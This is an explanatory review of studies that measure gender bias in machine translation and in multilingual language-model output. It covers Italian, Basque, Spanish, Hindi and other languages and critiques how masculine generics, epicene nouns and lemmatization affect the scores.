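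In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", both uses of "you" refer to the same person. TowerInstruct translated "dry" as the feminine "asciutta" and "being nice" with the masculine "bravo", giving that person two genders. A test that checks only one noun per sentence would miss this inconsistency.

In a study by Rescigno and colleagues, a trained linguist annotated TowerInstruct and mBART's Italian translations of real English talks. They count an error if the English specifies a gender and the Italian uses the other one. If the English is ambiguous and the Italian specifies a gender, they count it as bias, though they accept that the sentence may be a good translation.

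| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| man → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| woman → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| man → feminine (error) | 0 | 2 |
| woman → masculine (error) | 8 | 25 |
| ambiguous → masculine (bias) | 215 | 221 |
| ambiguous → feminine (bias) | 35 | 29 |

TowerInstruct seldom contradicted the gender given in the source, but far more often assigned a gender where the source was ambiguous. When the source referred to a woman and the Italian translation marked gender, the gender was correct in 104 of 112 cases (93%). When the source was ambiguous and the translation marked gender, 86% of the forms were masculine.

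Rescigno and colleagues' summary scores hide this, so the counts in the table are a better guide. TowerInstruct's recall for women is only 35%, but that score divides the correct feminine forms by all the English words tagged F, including pronouns that Italian leaves out. The precision score for men, 32%, has a similar problem because it counts every masculine form for an ambiguous person as wrong.

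A program can also make fewer errors but handle ambiguity worse. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 translations of each sentence from the program OPUS-MT before and after applying Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for removing gender from English word vectors. When a mechanic was called "she", the number of Ukrainian translations with a feminine noun rose from 72 to all 128. But when the mechanic was called "they", the program went from always choosing a man to always choosing a woman. WinoMT's accuracy score would rise with the change for "she" but would not reflect the new bias. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 100 studies and concludes that the problem has no simple technical fix.

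### Translating from and into Basque

Basque has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used it to study what translation programs do when the source gives no gender. They translated WinoMT into Basque with GPT-4o, corrected the result by hand and adapted details such as currency. Sentences that had differed only in "he" and "she" became identical, and removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences.

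Programs then translated these sentences into Spanish and French. Since either gender was correct, Murillo and colleagues compared the share of feminine forms for each job with the share of workers in that job in the Basque Country who are women. In the Spanish translations, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A correlation shows only whether jobs with more women get more feminine forms. It doesn't show whether there are enough of them overall. A second measure, GRAPE, does:

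GRAPE = share of a gender in the translations / its share in the job − 1

A score of 0 means the shares are equal, and 1 means the translations contain twice as much of that gender as expected. Every system overused the masculine. Housekeepers were the most extreme case, with a masculine score of 23.4 in Spanish. Since 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, this corresponds to roughly 85% masculine forms (24.4 × 3.5%). The conversion is approximate, because applying it to the published score for cashiers gives more than 100%.

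GRAPE also exaggerates differences between jobs. If half the people in a job are men, its masculine score can't exceed 1 even when every translation is masculine. The high scores therefore partly reflect how few men do these jobs. Nurses were the only group that several systems consistently made too feminine, with a score of only 0.18.

Matching employment figures is a doubtful goal for translation. A program that matched them perfectly would still be guessing each person's gender, and it would use feminine forms for most receptionists because most receptionists are women. The Spanish masculine may also be generic in some of these sentences. The comparison is useful because it shows that the programs default to the masculine much more often than anything they could have learned about who does which job would explain.

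A second Basque test, FLORES+Gender, covers translation into Basque rather than from it. It has 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version, and compares the quality of their Basque translations. Five of the 60 differences between the versions were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. These results are therefore little evidence that programs translate sentences about women into Basque less well.

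### Testing for neutral wording

A translator can often avoid choosing a gender by rewording. "Pensioners" is normally the masculine "los pensionistas" in Spanish, but "las personas pensionistas" (pensioned people) and "quienes reciben pensiones" (those who receive pensions) don't specify the people's gender. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) uses the mGeNTE dataset to test whether language models can reword in this way.

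For each of four languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), mGeNTE has 750 English sentences from the European Parliament that don't state people's gender and 750 that do. A model should translate the first group neutrally and the second with gendered forms.

WinoMT's scoring method would not work here, because "personas" is grammatically feminine. Savoldi and colleagues instead ask GPT-4o to judge the translations only by "social gender", not grammatical gender. By "social gender" they mean the gender a phrase assigns to people, which is closer to referential gender than to stereotypes. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations.

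The five open models tested were good at recognising which sentences were ambiguous, but much worse at translating them neutrally. In many cases, a model labelled a sentence "neutral" and then wrote a gendered translation. Larger models generally did better, as did models given guidelines on neutral wording. Italian and Greek were the hardest languages.

Savoldi and colleagues examined which parts of the prompt influenced the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and found that it hardly used the ambiguous sentence when labeling it. They suspect that the model just looks for words like "he" and "Mrs" and defaults to neutral if there are none. This works in mGeNTE, whose ambiguous sentences contain no such words, but might fail in longer texts where the clue comes several sentences earlier.

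### What to write when the gender is unknown

Researchers and translators disagree about how to translate a source that leaves gender ambiguous, but tests are scored as if one answer were right. ConGA counts a masculine generic as bias, and mGeNTE counts it as a failure.

**The masculine generic** is short and follows ordinary usage. Most of the gendered words in the Parliament's own translations of mGeNTE's ambiguous sentences are masculine generics. But experiments show that readers tend to think of men when they read them, and readers of a translation can't check the source. Someone who reads "el doctor" about one particular person will probably conclude that the English said "he". The masculine is therefore easier to defend for a group such as "citizens" than for an individual such as "the doctor".

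**Giving both forms** shows the reader that the source doesn't specify a person's gender. Since 2018, Google Translate has let users choose between a feminine and a masculine translation of some sentences. This works well for one person, but two people of unknown gender need four versions and three need eight. Writing both forms into one sentence avoids the extra versions but makes the sentence longer. Either way, the forms cover only women and men, which is one reason some people prefer wording that includes everyone.

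**Neutral wording** adds nothing to the source's meaning, and international institutions such as the European Parliament recommend it. But it takes skill, and when three professional translators neutralised the same sentences for mGeNTE, they produced identical wording in only 9% to 15% of cases. It can also remove something the writer meant. One speaker in the Parliament said that "we women" suffer most in war zones, and a translator who had to neutralise this in Italian wrote "people like me", which drops the reference to women.

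*Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) describes a split between researchers who promote gender-neutral translation and others who want to preserve gender. The two aims are compatible if a program uses neutral wording only where the source text does not indicate gender, but they conflict if it neutralises everything.

Evidence about what users want is harder to find than evidence about what translation programs do. *What the Harm?* (2024) reviewed 105 earlier papers on gender bias in translation to see how far, if at all, they had involved people. The tests described above score translations without input from the people who need them. A preference study would have to separate at least two groups, because the people a text describes may care more about being misgendered, while its readers may care more about length.

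Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that a program should offer several translations or ask the user when it can't resolve an ambiguity. The models' success at recognising ambiguous sentences in mGeNTE suggests that they could often tell when to ask. A nurse who translates "I am a nurse" into Italian can easily choose between "infermiera" and "infermiere". But a person reading a stranger's email usually doesn't know the answer, and nobody can answer thousands of questions about a long document. Programs would still need a default then.

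## Counting gender in multilingual text and language model output

Suppose a language model writes one set of Spanish stories about boys and another about girls, and describes every boy as "curioso" and every girl as "curiosa", the masculine and feminine forms of "curious". A program that compares the written forms finds no adjective in common and reports the greatest possible difference, even though the model described both groups in the same way.

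A common measure of such differences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of an adjective w in the two sets, and M(w) is the average of P(w) and Q(w), then

D = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [ P(w) / M(w) ] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [ Q(w) / M(w) ]

D is 0 bits if each adjective is equally frequent in both sets, and 1 bit if the sets have no adjectives in common. "Curioso" makes up all of the boys' adjectives and half of the average distribution, so the first sum is log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1. The same calculation for "curiosa" makes the second sum 1, so D is 1 bit. After lemmatization both sets contain only "curioso", and D is 0.

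Some Spanish adjectives, such as "valiente" (brave) and "amable" (kind), have one form for everybody. The table compares a few invented cases.

| Adjectives in the stories | D, written forms | D, dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|
| everyone is "curioso" or "curiosa" | 1.00 | 0 |
| in both sets, half are "curioso" or "curiosa" and half "valiente" | 0.50 | 0 |
| boys: 80% "valiente", 20% "amable"; girls: the reverse | 0.28 | 0.28 |
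| boys: 80% "travieso" (naughty), 20% "tierno" (tender); girls: 20% "traviesa", 80% "tierna" | 1.00 | 0.28 |

If a model uses the same adjectives for boys and girls, the divergence of the written forms equals the share of adjectives that change form with gender. The third row contains a real stereotype but has the lowest score for written forms.

### Bedtime stories in eight languages

In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 349,920 bedtime stories. They gave three small open models a description of a parent's nationality, religion and social class and asked for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. A larger model, Qwen-3-14B, then listed the adjectives that described each main character.

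Boys' and girls' stories by Llama-3.1-8B typically diverged more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, where adjectives agree in gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Those by Qwen-3-8B diverged about as much in both groups of languages.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report lemmatizing the adjectives or otherwise reducing them to a common form, and they don't say in which language Qwen-3-14B listed them. If Qwen copied the forms used in the stories, grammatical agreement alone could have produced the higher values for Llama.

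The result for Qwen-3-8B is some evidence against this. Qwen-3-14B listed the adjectives for both models, so copied gender endings should have raised the divergence in Spanish, Russian and Arabic whichever model wrote the stories. The keywords that Ouyang and colleagues print are in English, so Qwen-3-14B may have listed English adjectives, which have no gender endings. But it may also have switched between languages, listing "curious" for one story and "curiosa" for another. If a tenth of the adjectives kept their endings, that could raise the divergence by as much as 0.1 bits.

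The result for Llama is therefore not evidence that grammatical gender makes a model's stories more stereotyped, though that may be true. The stories are public, so anyone could repeat the calculation with dictionary forms. Any two samples differ by chance, perhaps more in some languages than in others, so it would also help to measure the divergence between random halves of the boys' stories.

They also found that, in every language tested, both 8B models used more words for communal traits, such as "loving" and "gentle", in stories for girls. This result is safer, and agreement can't explain it in English or Chinese. In *Biased Tales*, an earlier study of the same kind, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found 55% more attributes related to appearance when the main character was a girl. Such counts depend on what the words mean, so endings don't affect them as long as the masculine and feminine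 forms of an adjective go into the same category.

### Word lists in 55 languages

Other researchers count how often a text mentions women and men. The simplest way is to search for words from a list. For *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) started with about ten English nouns for women (such as "mother"), ten for men ("man") and ten for people of unspecified gender ("person"). Native speakers translated them into the other languages. The program counts the matches in each class, so "my mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count because of "mother". It then divides each count by the total number of words.

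Muller and colleagues sort the nouns by lexical gender, which they call semantic gender. German "Mädchen" (girl) therefore counts as feminine, and the list includes no nouns for things. They say that they use these words as a proxy for social gender.

Masculine generics still make counts hard to compare across languages. Spanish "abuelos" can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents", and "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents". Muller and colleagues count such words as both masculine and unspecified, so a Spanish sentence about someone's grandparents adds to the masculine count while its English translation doesn't.

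Their figures for two test collections show how much this could matter. All the sentences in other languages are translations from English, so they are about the same people as the originals. The table gives each class as a share of all words.

| Collection | Feminine | Masculine | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES (from Wikipedia), English | 0.121% | 0.065% | 0.379% |
| FLORES, average of all languages | 0.128% | 0.144% | 0.302% |
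| NTREX (news), English | 0.166% | 0.203% | 0.379% |
| NTREX, average of all languages | 0.180% | 0.224% | 0.329% |

In FLORES, the English sentences have nearly twice as many feminine words as masculine ones, but the average over all languages has more masculine words. The masculine share more than doubles from English to the average, while the feminine share hardly changes. Words like the Spanish "abuelos", which can mean "grandfathers" or "grandparents", would raise the masculine share in this way, although languages also differ in how they divide text into words and in how many forms their word lists contain.

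Muller and colleagues found 16 languages with more masculine than feminine words in all three of their collections (the third is a sample of web pages). They suggest that these languages have an inherent gender bias. For Spanish, French, Catalan and Italian, the masculine generic explains the result at least as well, but it can't explain the result for Indonesian, which has no grammatical gender.

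The lists also contain no pronouns or job titles, so they miss most references to people. On average, only 10% to 13% of the texts contained a listed word, ranging from about 2% in Korean to as much as 46% in Vietnamese. Vietnamese speakers use words such as "older brother" where English speakers use "I" and "you", so many of the Vietnamese matches may not refer to relatives.

### Finding the people in Spanish text

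Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, used a language model instead of the list. They gave GPT-4 Turbo one Spanish sentence at a time and asked it to find every noun and pronoun, decide whether each refers to a person, and give its grammatical gender. They then counted only the words that referred to people. On 100 sentences they had labelled by hand, the model found and classified 89% of the words correctly.

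They applied the method to samples from four collections of Spanish text with English translations: debates of the European Parliament, web pages and two sets of news articles. In the Spanish text, masculine words for people outnumbered feminine ones by between 3.9 and 6.0 to one. In the English text, they counted occurrences of nine male words, such as "he" and "man", and nine female ones, and found male-to-female ratios of between 1.1 and 3.4 to one.

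In the first sample of parliamentary debates, the English method found 55 words in 1,000 sentences and the Spanish method found 677. This gap between the languages means little because the two methods measure such different things, and Derner and colleagues advise caution about it. For example, "doctors" is on neither English list, but the Spanish method counts "doctores" as male.

Derner and colleagues made this choice deliberately. They argue that using the masculine plural for everybody makes women less visible and is therefore a form of bias. The experiments on masculine generics give this view some support. But the ratio then combines how often Spanish texts mention men with how often they use a masculine word for everybody.

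A simple calculation shows how much the second could contribute. Suppose that texts mention individual women and men equally often, and that a share g of all words for people are masculine generics. Then

masculine words / feminine words = (1 + g) / (1 − g)

With g at 50%, the ratio is 3 to 1. The overall ratio in the Spanish samples, 4.6 to 1, would require g to be 64%. That seems high, so the texts probably mention more men than women, but we can't tell how many more without separating the generics from the other masculine words.

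Epicene nouns have the opposite effect. GPT-4 Turbo counted "persona" (person), "gente" (people) and "víctima" (victim) as feminine, following the worked examples in its prompt, which counted "personas" as feminine. Derner and colleagues list 350 epicene words, 5.8% of all the words for people, of which 258 counted as feminine and 92 as masculine. Nearly a quarter of the 1,078 "female" words are feminine only in grammar. Without the epicene words, the overall ratio of male to female words rises from 4.6 to 5.9.

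Derner and colleagues (2025) later used the method on five collections of Valencian text and again found many more masculine words. In *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, Derner and Batistič (2025) studied what language models write in two other languages with grammatical gender. Some models mentioned women and men about equally often, while others mentioned men far more often. Since the same grammar applies to every model's text, grammar alone can't explain the difference between models, though some may use more masculine generics than others.

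### A test of stereotypes in 30 European languages

A test can also keep the text fixed and measure which gender a model treats as more likely. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) does this with first-person sentences. It takes 3,565 English sentences from a 2024 dataset by Matúš Pikuliak and colleagues. Each sentence expresses one of 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. "I am emotional", for example, fits the stereotype that women are emotional. In Slovak, a man says "Som emotívny" and a woman says "Som emotívna".

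To find such pairs in other languages, Rowe and colleagues had Google Translate translate each sentence twice, once after "The man said" and once after "The woman said". If the two versions differed by only one or two letters in a single word, they kept them as a pair. If the versions were identical, they counted the sentence as neutral and supplied the gender with a phrase such as "he said" or "the woman said". They discarded the rest. This produced 14,538 pairs in 20 languages and about 56,500 neutral sentences across all 30 languages.

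The test then compares how probable a model finds the two versions. If m and f are the average log probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word) of the masculine and the feminine version, then

r = 1 / (1 + e^(f − m))

A score above 0.5 means the model prefers the masculine form. (The article swaps m and f, but its results make sense only in this order.) Models often prefer masculine forms because those forms are more common, so a high score for one sentence is not evidence of a stereotype. Rowe and colleagues therefore divide the average score for stereotypes about men by the average for stereotypes about women. A result above 1 means the model leans towards the masculine more when the sentence fits a stereotype about men than when it fits one about women.

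Across 24 models and 30 languages, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Three of the 16 stereotypes tested were weak or reversed, including the stereotype that men are sexual. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and training models to follow instructions didn't reliably weaken them.

The division doesn't fully correct for the masculine default, so a language in which masculine forms are much more common would seem less stereotyped. Suppose a stereotype raises m − f by 0.2 for sentences about men and lowers it by 0.2 for sentences about women. Without a default, the scores are 0.55 and 0.45 and the ratio is 1.22. If a masculine default also adds 1 to m − f for every sentence, the scores are 0.77 and 0.69 and the ratio is only 1.11. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of stereotypes within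 one language.

Translation also limits what the test can find. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, argue that translating an existing dataset isn't enough, because stereotypes depend on culture. Rowe and colleagues accept that their sentences may reflect English-speaking countries and miss stereotypes specific to parts of Europe.

### Whether these studies confuse grammar with meaning

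Xiao and Li, who tried to remove grammatical gender from the vectors of language models, say that Derner and colleagues failed to distinguish the grammatical gender of nouns from "social semantic gender". They also say that EuroGEST's labels equate grammatical with semantic gender. Their "semantic gender" covers both lexical gender and stereotypes. They make these criticisms in a few sentences and don't test them.

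Derner and colleagues partly confuse grammatical gender with the gender of people. The main purpose of their method is to separate nouns for things from references to people, and it excluded 86% of the nouns and pronouns in the Spanish samples. In the first sample of parliamentary debates, the ratio of masculine to feminine words is 1.1 to one for all nouns and pronouns, but 4.0 to one for those that refer to people. Among the words for people, however, they treat grammatical gender as the gender of the person, which is wrong for "persona" and doubtful for "doctores". They acknowledge both problems, and counting "persona" as feminine lowered the ratio they found.

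EuroGEST mostly keeps referential gender separate from stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues use grammar to identify the speaker's gender and content to identify the stereotype. In "Som emotívna", the ending agrees with the speaker, so it shows referential gender. The stereotype comes from the content, which is the same in the masculine and feminine versions. When they had translators check the labels, they asked only whether the grammar shows the speaker to be a woman or a man, and told them to ignore stereotypes. The translators agreed with 94.5% of the labels in the languages with gendered forms.

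Epicene nouns are not a problem here either. Spanish-speaking women and men both say "soy una buena persona" (I am a good person), so the two translations would be identical and the sentence would count as neutral. The results are similar in languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where the versions differ only in "the man said" or "the woman said". If the test mainly measured grammatical gender, it should have found little in these languages.

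This criticism does apply to a small group of EuroGEST sentences about romance. When Google Translate translated "I asked the artist on a date" into some languages, it made the artist a woman when the speaker was a man, and a man when the speaker was a woman. The gendered ending then shows the artist's gender but is labeled as the speaker's.

### Asking a model and having it write a script

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' answers about women's and men's roles with the characters they generate. The researchers first asked 695 people recruited on Facebook in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household activities in their country. Only 30 respondents were American, but their answers closely matched official employment figures (a correlation of 0.95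 over the 12 jobs).

Kazemi and colleagues asked eight models the same question. They also had the models create media, such as a script for a short video about "an American person working as a medical doctor", and recorded the main character's gender. The models' direct answers matched the local survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. For those five, the average share of men rose from 44% in direct answers to 66% in media. Seven of the eight models produced a larger share of men in media than in direct answers, six of them significantly. The exception, UlizaLlama3, had been trained on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

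The table shows results by language for all models tested in that language. An asterisk marks changes that are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Language and country | Men, when asked | Men, in media |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Swahili, Kenya | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 40.8% | 50.3%* |
| English, United States | 41.1% | 51.3%* |
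| English, India | 46.6% | 51.3%* |
| English, Kenya | 44.9% | 51.3%* |
| English, Nigeria | 43.0% | 51.3%* |

The figure for media is the same in all four English rows, so Kazemi and colleagues probably did not calculate it separately for each country. It may be an average for all English prompts. The contrast between English and Hindi or Yoruba is still large, but the differences among the English rows probably come only from the direct answers.

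Simple instructions didn't solve the problem. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced representation or told the models not to default to a man, most models overrepresented women. Asking for balance lowered GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling the models to match the country's real demographics didn't reliably improve the results.

### How the program identified a character's gender

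GPT-4o-mini labeled the gender of the characters in every language. It first classified whether a text had a single main character and then whether that character was a woman or a man. Unclear cases counted as halfway between the two.

Two people checked 160 of the texts. When both gave the character a specific gender, GPT-4o-mini's label matched theirs 97% of the time. However, they read English translations. Yoruba and Swahili have no separate words for "he" and "she", and translation programs tend to use "he" when the original doesn't specify. A translation could therefore have turned a character of unstated gender into a man, and the check would not have revealed this. The check also doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini correctly interpreted the word endings, names and family words in the original texts.

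Masculine generics could explain part of the result in Hindi, which shows the largest change. The published example of a Hindi prompt asks for an Indian "vyakti" (person) shown as a doctor. "Vyakti" is grammatically masculine whatever the person's gender, and the verb in the prompt is masculine too. A model may continue with masculine verbs only because they agree with the noun, but GPT-4o-mini could infer from them that the character is a man. The masculine prompt could also lead a model to write about a man.

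The direct question had no such wording, and even its Hindi version was in English except for the name of the role. The rise from 50.5% to 84.4% therefore reflects a change of language and grammar as well as the switch from answering a question to writing a script.

Masculine generics can't be the explanation in Yoruba, which has no grammatical gender, or in Swahili, which puts nouns for women and men in the same noun class. The share of men rose by 33 percentage points in Yoruba, almost as much as in Hindi, so masculine generics are unlikely to account for the whole pattern. The share of men rose most among cooks, but that figure needs particular caution because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer".

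Hausa distinguishes masculine and feminine only in the singular, and the published prompt refers to the doctors in the plural, as "some Nigerians". The prompt therefore has no masculine form that refers to the character, which may be one reason Hausa shows no significant change. The plural may have made the gender of some characters less clear, but it can't often have removed the main character, because GPT-4o-mini found only 644 texts without a single main character across all the languages.

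These explanations could be tested separately. Speakers of each language could read the original texts and mark whether a name, a kinship term or only a verb ending indicates each character's gender. If only verb endings identify many of the "men" in the Hindi scripts as male, the real change is smaller than it seems. The Yoruba readers could count how many characters have a stated gender.
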